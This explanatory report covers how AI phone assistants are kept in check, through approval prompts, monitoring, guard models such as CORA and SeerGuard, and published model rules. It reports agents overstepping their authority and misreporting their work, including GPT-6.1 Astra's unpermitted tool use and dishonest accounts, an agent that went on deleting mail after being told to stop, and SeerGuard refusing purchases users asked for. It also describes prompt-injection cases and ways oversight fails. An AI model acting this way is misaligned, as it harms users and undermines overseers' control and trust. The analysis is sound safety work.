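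The greater difficulty is that Google oversees the certification of its own competitors. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Strict criteria would protect users but could also protect Gemini from competition. Requiring Gemini to pass the same tests would be a good check on this, because any unreasonable criterion Google wrote would also apply to Gemini.

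An intermediary could reduce the risk most, because it can limit what an outside company receives even if that company is careless or dishonest. It could also apply the same rules to every assistant, such as asking the user before any payment. This would enforce a form of least privilege without relying on the outside assistant's model.

The drawback is that the outside assistant works only as well as the agent it has to go through. If Apple's agent misinterprets the request about the flight number, a better model in the outside assistant can't help. Without access to the mailbox, the outside assistant also can't detect that the airline has moved the flight. Apple might learn what people ask its competitors' assistants to do. Apple calls its proposed agent "AI-native", so it presumably contains a language model, which can make mistakes and be manipulated by hidden instructions like any other.

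Whether an intermediary satisfies Article 6(7) depends largely on whether Siri AI has to use it too. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple's proposal would protect privacy by limiting the data that virtual assistants could access, while Apple promises them the same features and capabilities as Siri AI. Apple can do both if Siri AI is subject to the same limits. If Siri AI can bypass the intermediary and read the user's mailbox directly, outside assistants will be worse at any task that requires understanding the user's affairs.

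### The safety costs of keeping others out

People may still want to use outside assistants that are excluded from the official route. On Android, accessibility services let an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. They exist for screen readers and other aids for disabled people, but malware has long abused them. An assistant developer without access to Computer Control can ask users to switch on such a service, which gives much broader access than a virtual window restricted to a few apps. It is unclear how many people would agree to this, and therefore how much risk the exclusion creates.

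An iPhone doesn't offer apps an equivalent service, so users who want a workaround are more likely to connect the assistant to their email account. Others will paste messages into a chatbot or upload screenshots. In these cases the phone can't limit what the assistant does with the data, so Apple's concern for private messages doesn't protect the user.

Excluding rival assistants from deep access also makes it harder for users to leave one that handles their data badly. Someone who doesn't want human reviewers to see screenshots of the tasks Gemini does for them can turn off the setting that allows it, but can't switch to a more private assistant with the same abilities on the same phone. The European Commission counts this choice among the safeguards in its decision.

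Equal access would remove one reason developers use the workarounds, but the workarounds would still be available. A developer whose assistant fails certification could still ask users to turn on an accessibility service, so Google would also have to police how assistants use these services without disabling the tools that blind users depend on.

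## Confirming, watching and stopping an action

An assistant that has every permission it needs, including any from companies, can still do something its user doesn't want. The user can approve each action before it happens (approval), watch the assistant work and interrupt it (monitoring), or check afterwards what it did (review).

Suppose an assistant has to send a landlord an electricity meter reading. Approval requires the user to be reachable when the message is ready, and the request has to show the recipient and the number. Monitoring takes more effort, because the user has to watch the screen, notice that the assistant has opened the wrong chat, and react before it taps "Send". Review can wait until the evening, but it requires a readable record and a way to correct mistakes, which is easy the next day for a wrong meter reading but hard for a photo sent to the wrong person.

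### How Apple decides when to ask

Siri AI asks for approval of some actions and not others. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, explains how the system chooses:

1. Siri's model picks an app intent, such as deleting a photo, and fills in its details.
2. Before the intent runs, the system looks up its risk data. Apple attaches this data to each schema according to the side effects, and an intent inherits it from the schema it adopts. Deleting data, sending data out and changing shared content all count as risky.
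3. The system also considers its own current state.
4. It combines the two into one judgement of how risky the action is at that moment.
5. If the risk is high, it asks the user to confirm.
6. If the user agrees, the intent runs. If the user declines, the system blocks it and the app's code never starts.

Apple uses a kitchen timer to show why fixed risk data isn't enough. Even setting a timer carries some risk, because the timer can have a label that the model writes. An attacker who has planted instructions in something the model reads could get it to copy them into the label, and the model would read them again when the user asks for a list of timers. Asking the user to confirm every timer would be absurd, so the system uses its current state to decide when to ask. Apple's engineers don't list what this state includes, but presumably it includes whether the model has just read text from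 a stranger.

Siri responds on the lock screen, so a thief could ask it for private data or tell it to delete something. Each intent therefore has an authentication policy, which can require the user to unlock the phone first. Schemas come with a default policy that developers can make stricter, but an app that weakens it won't build. For a custom intent with no schema, developers must remember to set the policy themselves.

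Developers who build their own agent with Apple's tools can add a similar check. In Apple's example, a tea app has an agent that can order tea. Ordinary code runs before every tool call and prompts the user to confirm if the call is to the ordering tool. If the user refuses, the code returns an error and the order doesn't go through.

In both designs, software triggers the confirmation request, so the model can't skip it. This avoids the failure Kovalenko and Redchych found when they left the decision to a small model. However, the software triggers a request only for actions it rates as risky, and Apple's talk gives no figures for how often those ratings are wrong.

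### Google's controls during a task

Before Gemini's screen automation starts a task, it may show an action plan, which the user can change by typing a correction. During the task, it may pause and ask the user to "take control", for example to enter a password or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a transaction. The user does this step directly in the app, so the password never has to appear in the chat. For smaller steps, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address, Google says Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation.

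The user can tap "View progress" to watch the virtual window, and can stop the task from there, from the chat or from a live notification. When the user switches to something else, a small notification stays at the top of the screen, and Google doesn't let the user dismiss it. The 24-hour activity history planned for the Privacy Dashboard will be of limited help in reviewing what the assistant did, because it will list apps and not individual actions.

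Google's cautious wording is justified because Gemini can make mistakes, such as buying something without permission. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and holds the user responsible for the results. Yet much of Gemini's appeal is that it keeps working in the background after the user closes the chat. Following Google's advice would mean watching for several minutes while Gemini shops for groceries.

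A stop control has to work even if the model ignores the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued when she told it to stop. A typed "stop" is more text for the model to interpret, whereas a button can end the agent loop in software, though neither can recall a message the agent has already sent.

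### What a filter and a busy user let through

Suppose an assistant attempts 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a filter flags 9 of the harmful ones and 5% of the 990 harmless ones. The user then gets about 58 prompts, roughly one in six of them for a harmful action. If the user reads only half the prompts and approves the rest unread, an average of 4.5 flagged harmful actions go through, plus the one the filter missed, for a total of 5.5. With these invented numbers, getting the user to read every prompt would stop more harmful actions than getting the filter to catch every harmful action.

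| Change | Prompts | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 58 | 5.5 |
| The filter flags all 10 harmful actions | About 59 | 5.0 |
| The filter flags only 1% of harmless actions | About 19 | 5.5 |
| The user reads 90% of the prompts | About 58 | 1.9 |

Making the filter perfect at finding harm prevents only half a harmful action, because the user still approves many prompts without reading them. Reducing false alarms helps only if a user who gets 19 prompts reads a larger share of them than a user who gets 58. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that anyone who reads a prompt will recognise a harmful action.

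### Whether people keep reading

The longest record of people approving an AI's work comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, when they also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell.

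This looks like habituation, the tendency to react less to something that keeps recurring. But the agents may also have improved during those months, which would justify some of the extra trust, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they think reflects longer queues rather than more careful reading.

Some users stop reading confirmation prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could not judge it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but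 barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience.

The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Companies might misread these approvals as a sign that users want fewer checks, and an assistant that learns from a user's past approvals could treat those given out of tiredness as consent. Experienced users don't all stop supervising, though. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong.

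Developers see far more prompts than most phone owners and know more about what the agent is doing. In August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

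One group had to approve all 18 actions, and they blocked only 59.6% of the seven unwanted ones. A second group saw prompts only for actions that a model flagged as needing approval. The model flagged all seven unwanted actions and only three others, so most prompts deserved a refusal, but this group blocked only 53.9% of the unwanted actions. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably stricter.

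The third group set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action and blocked about 40% of unwanted actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan found that 148 unwanted actions went through in this group, 133 because a person approved them and 15 because of an "allow" rule. Participants may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by setting the rules.

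These figures have several limitations. The most popular unwanted action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of 34 people in the first group approved. That group approved only about a third of the other unwanted actions. Someone who accepts $12 travel insurance may want it, even though the assistant was not told to buy it. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Some joined the third group after random assignment had ended.

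### What a prompt has to show

Some harmful actions look normal in a confirmation prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier misleads the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

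One study tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The first prompt gave only a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated the consequence in one place: the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoices.

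| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain. Between the last two designs, the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with organised information, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, both designs led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

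In the example with 1,000 actions, about 6 harmful actions would get through with the short description, even if the user looked at every prompt, and about 3 with the prompt organised by consequence. But at 33 seconds each, 58 of these longer prompts would take roughly half an hour, twice as long as the short ones. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which probably made people more alert than they are in daily life. On the other hand, phone owners know their own affairs better than volunteers know an invented company's.

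This suggests that phone assistants should ask for confirmation rarely and explain properly when they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. A prompt to confirm deleting 40 photos could show that they will stay in a "recently deleted" album for a month, so the user wouldn't need to think carefully about a step that is easily undone.

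### Watching an agent work

Monitoring an agent can help people notice things they would miss on their own. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they might not want, such as a pre-ticked box for an expensive extra. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for them when they supervised an agent.

Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which the interface showed side by side. They focused so narrowly on parts of the display that they became less aware of the dark patterns, and they felt less in control. They were also frustrated when the agent chose among several good options without asking. A confirmation before payment doesn't solve that problem, because by then the agent has already picked the product.

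A better display may help people supervise an assistant. *Task-State Governance* (2026) compared supervision through a chat with supervision through a console that showed the state of the task. Its 37 participants trusted the console more (5.54 against 4.36 on average) and felt better able to recover from errors (5.56 against 4.63). These ratings measure how people felt, and greater trust is useful only if people also catch more mistakes. A reassuring screen could make them look less closely.

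### Choosing a threshold with CORA

If users' attention is scarce, software should reserve it for the actions most likely to cause harm. It is hard to decide how suspicious an action must look before the software stops it. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) sets this threshold with a statistical method called conformal risk control. Before a phone agent taps or types anything, a model called the Guardian scores the proposed action's risk from 0 to 1. Actions at or below the threshold run automatically. For the others, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether the agent should ask the user, reconsider or give up.

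To set the threshold, the developers need a calibration set of *n* actions that they have already labelled harmful or harmless. They also choose a budget, α, for harmful actions that run without anyone stopping them. For any threshold *t*, let *H(t)* be the number of harmful actions in the set with a score of *t* or less, which are the ones that would slip through. CORA uses the largest *t* for which:

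```
(H(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α
```

The extra 1 in the numerator covers the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and is allowed to run. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the calibration actions and the next one is equally likely. Under that assumption, the next action's expected harm equals the average over all *n* + 1 actions, which the rule keeps at or below α.

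When harmful actions are rare, a filter with a budget that sounds strict may block hardly any of them. Suppose the developers calibrate on the 1,000 actions from the earlier example, 10 of them harmful, and choose a budget of 1%. The rule allows nine of the ten to run, because (9 + 1) / 1,001 is just under 1%. They would need a budget of about 0.2% to let through only one, as the filter in the example does.

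Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget ensures that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and only 100 run, 10 harmful ones would meet the 1% budget while making up 10% of what the agent did. The rule also treats all harmful actions equally, so sending someone the wrong photo counts as much as emptying a bank account.

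Exchangeability is a strong assumption on a phone. Apps change their screens, users install new apps, and each step depends on the one before. CORA gives more weight to calibration data from apps the user is likely to open, and keeps steps from the same task together when dividing the data. CORA acknowledges that these measures don't fully restore the guarantee. An attacker who designs a screen to get a low risk score would also break the assumption.

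The results are mixed. On 1,075 held-out actions with a 5% budget, 2.42% were harmful and ran. In a separate test of the Diagnostician at the same threshold, the figure was 5.67%, which is over budget. On 150 risky phone tasks written for the study, 4.37% of all steps were harmful and ran with CORA, compared with 3.58% when the phone agent AutoGLM worked without it. CORA let far more steps run (79.80% compared with 44.44%), so a smaller share of those steps was harmful (5.34% compared with 6.42%). The study's "Goal Achievement Rate" is the proportion of steps that run, and doesn't show whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

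False alarms varied even more. On ordinary tasks written for the study, CORA intervened in 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, a test by other researchers, it raised a false alarm in 53.92% of the harmless cases. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is per step and the second is per case, but a user who got prompts at the second rate would soon stop reading them.

### Predicting consequences with SeerGuard

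*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for phone agents that predicts the consequence of an action before it runs, which a risk score doesn't show the user. The system first rejects openly harmful requests, such as one to forward all verification codes to a stranger. Then, for each action the agent proposes, a model looks at the current screen, describes in words what the next screen would show, and labels the action safe or unsafe. The task ends if an action is labelled unsafe.

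Describing the next screen takes less computation than generating a picture of it, and the description contains most of what matters for safety. For example, the model can predict that a tap would open a payment page without predicting the colour of the buttons. On yes-or-no questions about the next screen, the model was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for people. Guessing would score about 50% if the answers were evenly split.

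SeerGuard greatly reduced harmful behaviour on MobileSafetyBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues used for Aura, but it made the agents less useful. The figures below are calculated from the combined scores that Yu and colleagues report for 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | With SeerGuard | Low-risk tasks completed | With SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
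| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 16% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% | 13% | 42% | 34% |

The two stronger agents no longer completed about a quarter of the low-risk tasks they had completed before. The training data may explain part of this. In one example, the user asks for a white T-shirt from Amazon, and tapping the checkout button is labelled unsafe because it leads to an unauthorised payment. But the user did ask to buy the shirt, so a confirmation would suit this case much better than a refusal. The user could then approve the price and finish the purchase.

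The confirmation could also include SeerGuard's prediction, giving the user the kind of consequence statement that worked best for Hossain and colleagues. An incorrect prediction would then be worse than a vague prompt, because it would reassure the user about the wrong outcome. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by building their statement from a record of what the agent did and letting the user open the evidence. That works for past steps, but the system still has to predict the effect of the next tap.

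The checks take about 1.7 seconds per action, which adds about 20 seconds to a twelve-step ride booking. This delay is minor when the task runs in the background.

### Tasks that run while nobody is watching

Some assistants, such as Gemini Spark and Claude Duet, keep working when the user is away. A sleeping user can't monitor them, and a notification at the top of the screen doesn't help. The user has to give approval before the task starts, or the assistant has to wait for it.

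Approving an action in advance is risky because the situation can change. Suppose a user agrees at 11 pm that the assistant should buy a $40 train ticket when sales open at 6 am. By then, the fare may have risen to $95. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact action the user saw and checking with the user again if the details change. The software would then buy the ticket at $40 but stop at $95. The user could also set a $60 limit the night before, so that the assistant could accept a somewhat higher fare without deciding for itself what is reasonable.

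If the assistant waits for approval, the user may miss a cheap ticket, but waiting does much less harm in most other tasks. An assistant can sort email overnight and draft replies for the user to approve together in the morning, although the user may approve 30 drafts in a queue as carelessly as 30 separate prompts. A cautious rule would let an unattended assistant make only changes that the user can reverse, unless the user has approved a particular exception.

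Some proposals for keeping supervisors alert suit companies better than phone owners. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests having several people supervise long tasks in shifts and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. A phone usually has one owner, who benefits from every finished errand. The proposed "canaries", planted test cases that show whether a supervisor is paying attention, could work on a phone. The assistant might occasionally ask the owner to approve an invented payment to a stranger, cancel it whatever the answer, and point out the error if they agreed. Many people would find this annoying, and some might start to treat real warnings as tests.

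A phone could watch for signs that the user has stopped reading approval requests carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. If someone has approved the last ten requests in under a second each, the phone could hold the next payment until they type the amount. Users would tolerate this extra step only if the phone reserved it for serious actions.

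### Whether supervision defeats the purpose

People delegate tasks to save time and attention. If they have to watch every step, they might as well do the job themselves, perhaps faster. This is a strong objection to Google's advice to monitor Gemini. Someone who watches it fill a shopping cart for five minutes has saved some tapping but no time. Users will also stop watching once the first few orders go well.

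The objection is weaker against confirmation at well-chosen moments, which can save time overall. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants worked with an agent on multi-step tasks. Asking for confirmation at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with asking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check can catch a wrong date before the agent has chosen flights and a hotel around it. The study measured efficiency, so it doesn't show that intermediate checks prevent more harm.

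Users want the assistant to interrupt them for some decisions. The participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* were happy to hand over routine steps but wanted to choose the product themselves. Someone who asks the assistant to find a birthday present for their mother may enjoy picking one of three suggestions, but gains nothing from approving each page it opens during the search.

Even so, confirmation alone can't keep users safe. In Yan's simulation, people who saw every action still let through 40% of those they hadn't asked for. A $50 spending limit, or a one-minute delay in which the user can cancel an outgoing message, protects users even when they approve everything without reading it.

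## How the model should behave when it acts for someone

Spending limits and confirmation prompts restrict what an assistant can do, but its model still has to work out what the user meant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. A confirmation prompt might save the files, but a better model would not have proposed deleting them.

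If the request was unclear, a sensible human helper would ask what it meant. They would leave other folders alone, move files instead of deleting them, and explain afterwards where everything went. AI companies try to train their models to behave similarly, and some publish documents that describe this behavior.

### The rules OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic does the same for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026. These documents cover the models behind Dots and Claude Duet, but not Siri AI or Gemini. Under both documents, a model that acts for someone should behave in much the same way.

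| | Model Spec | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Act only on what the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, including the costs | Keep to the work that the user requested and authorised, as a good professional would |
| **Side effects** | Prefer reversible steps, disrupt as little as possible, and disclose anything irreversible | Make choices visible and reversible where possible |
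| **Pausing** | Check if the request is ambiguous or the user might regret it on reflection | Avoid needless waiting, but consider a pause just before a destructive step |
| **Reporting** | Admit failure and make actions easy to follow | Be honest about what was and wasn't done, and about mistakes |

OpenAI added its principles on scope and side effects in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares the model to a consultant who works under a "Scope of Work" for a client. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples from the October edition. In one example, the model proposes a $4,000 budget limit and a 24-hour deadline before booking a business trip to London. It must respect both limits, even if exceeding one would serve the user's interests.

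In another example, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The user's instruction doesn't authorise ChatGPT to lie to other people, so it may not invent a death in the family. It has to tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay the fee.

Suppose a user has let the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the model has to stop, even if the invoice is under the limit. The user agreed to payments to a familiar account, and the new one may belong to a fraudster.

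The October edition also lowered the authority level of the principle on side effects. Under the Model Spec, no message can override a root-level rule, but a user or an app's developer can explicitly override a user-level one. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that control of side effects is now a user-level principle. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets that OpenAI moved it down from root level, but passes on an assessment that little changes in practice because of what users could already permit.

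The lower level makes sense for a user who wants old screenshots deleted without a message about each one. But a company building an assistant on a GPT model could also switch off the default for all its customers, which is less reassuring. A related root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. Without this rule, a model that mistook a real inbox for a simulated one could delete messages that somebody needs.

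### When to ask and when to proceed

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects a model that acts to fill in missing details by itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". It can't ask about every detail, so it needs some way to decide which ones matter. A simple rule is to ask if the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of interrupting:

```
ask if  p × L > c

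p = the chance that the model's guess is wrong
L = the loss if it acts on a wrong guess
c = the cost of interrupting the user
```

Suppose a user says, "Text Anna that I'm running late," and has two Annas in her contacts. The model picks the one she texts every day and has a 5% chance of being wrong. If texting the wrong Anna would cause $2 worth of embarrassment, the expected loss is 10 cents. Asking her which Anna she means would take $1 worth of her attention, so the model should send the text without asking. If the text contains a medical result and texting the wrong Anna would do $500 worth of harm, the expected loss is $25, so the model should ask, even though the chance of error is still 5%.

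These numbers are invented, and the rule assumes that the user's answer would settle the question. The model may also have better options than asking or guessing. It could lower *p* without disturbing anyone by checking the calendar for today's lunch with Anna, although it would read more private data than the request strictly needed. Or it could lower *L* by choosing a milder action, such as saving the medical message as a draft.

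A model sometimes needs to check with the user even when it has explicit permission to proceed. In an example from the October Model Spec that thezvi quotes, a user tells the model to find a nearby restaurant and order chicken pad thai if it costs under $20. An old order confirmation that the model can see mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask, before ordering, whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without mentioning the allergy would ignore the danger, while adding the note without asking would disclose health information to a restaurant the user didn't choose.

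thezvi finds the example odd because pad thai normally contains peanuts, so someone with a severe allergy would hardly order it. That could mean the order is for somebody else, which is another reason to ask. The possible loss is so large, and the question so short, that the rule gives a clear answer even if the model considers an allergic reaction very unlikely.

### Where the rule fails

The model has to estimate *p* itself, and its estimate may be badly wrong. If it puts the chance of choosing the wrong Anna at 0.1%, the expected loss from sending the medical result appears to be only 50 cents, so it sends the message without asking. If the true chance is 5%, it has skipped a question that would have avoided an expected loss of $25.

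The problem gets worse as the stakes rise. If a mistake would lose $500 and an interruption costs $1, the model should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 0.2%. To apply the rule, it would have to distinguish a 0.1% chance of error from a 0.3% chance, which is implausibly precise for a guess about what somebody meant. If the loss is only $2, the threshold is 50%, so a rough estimate is enough. The rule therefore works best for small matters, and for serious ones it is safer for the model to ask however certain it seems.

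The model may also lack the information to estimate *L*. It can flag deleting a folder as risky, but may miss that closing an account also closes the email address the user needs to recover her other passwords. The burden of asking also varies. A question at 3 am is more disruptive than one at lunch, and each unnecessary question makes the user less likely to read the next one carefully. Some losses fall on other people, whom the user may have overlooked and the model may have left out of its estimate.

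### "Cancel my subscriptions I don't use"

With this request, the user has clearly authorised some cancellations, but "use" could mean opening an app, benefiting from a service in the background, or getting enough out of it to justify the price. The model also has only some of the evidence. The phone may record that nobody has opened a film app since July, even though the family watches films through the same service on the television every evening.

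Suppose the assistant finds these five subscriptions in the user's email and card statements:

| Subscription | Signs of use | Cost of a wrong cancellation | Sensible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film streaming** | No use on the phone or in the account's viewing history since July | A few minutes to subscribe again, perhaps at a higher price | Cancel it |
| **Language course, paid until June** | Last lesson in March | Almost nothing, if access continues until June | Turn off renewal |
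| **Cloud storage** | The user never opens the app, but the phone saves photos there every night | Possibly the photos | Keep it |
| **Family music plan** | The user hasn't played a song for a year, but her sister listens daily | The sister loses access | Ask |
| **Old website** | One yearly charge and few visitors | The site, and perhaps an email address that depends on it | Ask |

A search for rarely opened apps would put the user's cloud storage near the top of the list, though the user may miss it more than any other subscription. Some storage services eventually delete files that exceed their free allowance, so the damage might appear only months later. Before cancelling any service that holds data, the model should find out what happens to the data and whether the user has another copy. Downloading a copy first is sensible if there is room for it, but the model should still ask the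 user, because an export may leave out shared albums or comments.

Turning off renewal is the less drastic choice for the language course. The user stops paying and has until June to change her mind. Deleting the account would also end the payments, but it might erase her progress, and she didn't ask for that.

The assistant can ask about both doubtful cases at once: "I can stop the film service and the language course now. Your sister still uses the music plan, and cancelling the old website would delete it. Do you want to cancel either of those?" This gives the user the two facts she needs, and she can answer in a few words.

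Asking the user about several doubts at once can be worthwhile even when none of them justifies a question on its own. Suppose a model is about to cancel five small subscriptions. Each has a 20% chance of being one the user wants to keep, and each mistake would cost $3 to fix. The expected loss is 60 cents per subscription, which is less than the $1 worth of attention an interruption takes. A model that considers them one at a time will therefore cancel all five without asking, including, on average, one that the user wanted. The expected loss for all five is $3, so it is better to show the user a single list that takes $1.50 worth of attention to read. Five separate questions would take $5 worth, which is more than the expected loss.

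A list can also grow so long that the user approves it without reading it. The model should put data loss and effects on other people first, or leave out trivial items.

Cancelling often leads to new choices. The film service may offer three months at half price if the user stays. Accepting would create a new commitment, so the model should decline or report the offer. The cancellation form may also require a reason for leaving. As with the bereavement exception, the model shouldn't make one up.

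"I've cancelled your unused subscriptions" would be a poor final report, and probably a false one. A useful report might read:

- **Language course:** I turned off renewal. You can use it until 14 June.
- **Film service:** I submitted the cancellation, but the company hasn't confirmed it. The next payment of $16 is due on 18 December.
- **Music plan and website:** I kept both, as you asked.
- **Cloud storage:** I kept it because your phone saves photos there.

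A model is most likely to get the second item wrong, because cancellation often takes several pages and the last button may come after a screen that looks final. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) similarly warn about purchases by dots that "approval alone doesn’t confirm an order" and that users should look for the merchant's confirmation. The report should also mention anything the assistant did along the way, such as downloading files or opening a chat with customer service, and any mistake it made, even one it has already fixed.

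### How often models ask

Researchers have mostly found that models ask too few clarifying questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, summarises several earlier results. On ClarifyMT-Bench, ten language models were consistently biased against asking, and the bias grew as conversations went on. On Noisy-ToolBench, which removes or garbles details in requests for tool use, agents tended to invent the missing details. On a phone, an agent could make up a delivery date or guess a recipient, and ordinary software would accept the tool call as well formed.

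*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise a question as ambiguous when asked to classify it, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Models given relevant documents answered more accurately but were less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The study covered factual questions, not actions. If the same happens on a phone, an assistant that has searched the user's email may become more willing to guess what she wants, even if the search didn't make that clearer.

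Training probably explains part of this. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, not to judge when they need more information. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains a model to do both. For each question the model asks, a fixed reference model estimates how likely the correct answer is with the user's reply and without it. The more the reply raises that likelihood, the larger the reward. A separate part of the reward teaches the model when to ask.

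This method needs training examples with a known correct answer, such as which year's figure someone wanted from a financial table. Personal errands rarely have one, since nobody has written down which subscriptions a user would miss. A question can also be informative and still not be worth asking. Asking the user whether to call a new folder "Bills" or "Invoices" would settle the matter, but she can easily rename it later.

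Assistants should not be rewarded simply for asking more questions. One that asks about everything would do well on a test made up only of ambiguous requests, but a user who has to answer a question about every subscription saves little effort compared with cancelling them herself. *AgentAbstain* avoids this problem by pairing cases in which the agent should hold back with similar ones in which it should act.

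### Overstepping and false reports

There are fewer figures on how often models exceed what a user authorised. The ClawsBench results cover unsafe actions in general, and Kovalenko and Redchych's count of unconfirmed deletions and sends comes from one small model.

False reports are harder to count, because someone has to compare what the model claimed with what it did. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's responses in typical ChatGPT traffic were deceptive, down from 4.8% for its earlier model o3. These figures covered several kinds of deception, including false claims to have completed a task. Most of that traffic was ordinary chat, so the rate for errands could be higher or lower. If the rate for errands were also 2.1%, someone who delegates five a day would receive about three deceptive reports a month.

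On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. This is the clearest recent sign that these problems can get worse from one model to the next. Astra was a general model for ChatGPT and for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rather than a phone assistant. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She also criticised how it told users about the work it had done.

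Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that in internal tests, Astra used external tools and services without asking permission and was dishonest about which actions it had taken. The press reports give no rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the problem was or whether it would affect a task like filling a shopping cart. Engadget also reports that OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites. The harm to someone whose private photo is posted is much the same whether the agent misread the request or took a shortcut.

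Astra had also become less prone to "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it is difficult to balance keeping an agent in scope with letting it push through obstacles. On a phone, the obstacle might be a cancellation page that requires a call to customer service. A persistent model makes the call where a lazy one gives up, and the user may want either. If training rewards only finished tasks, a model can learn to treat limits as obstacles, or to report success when it has failed.

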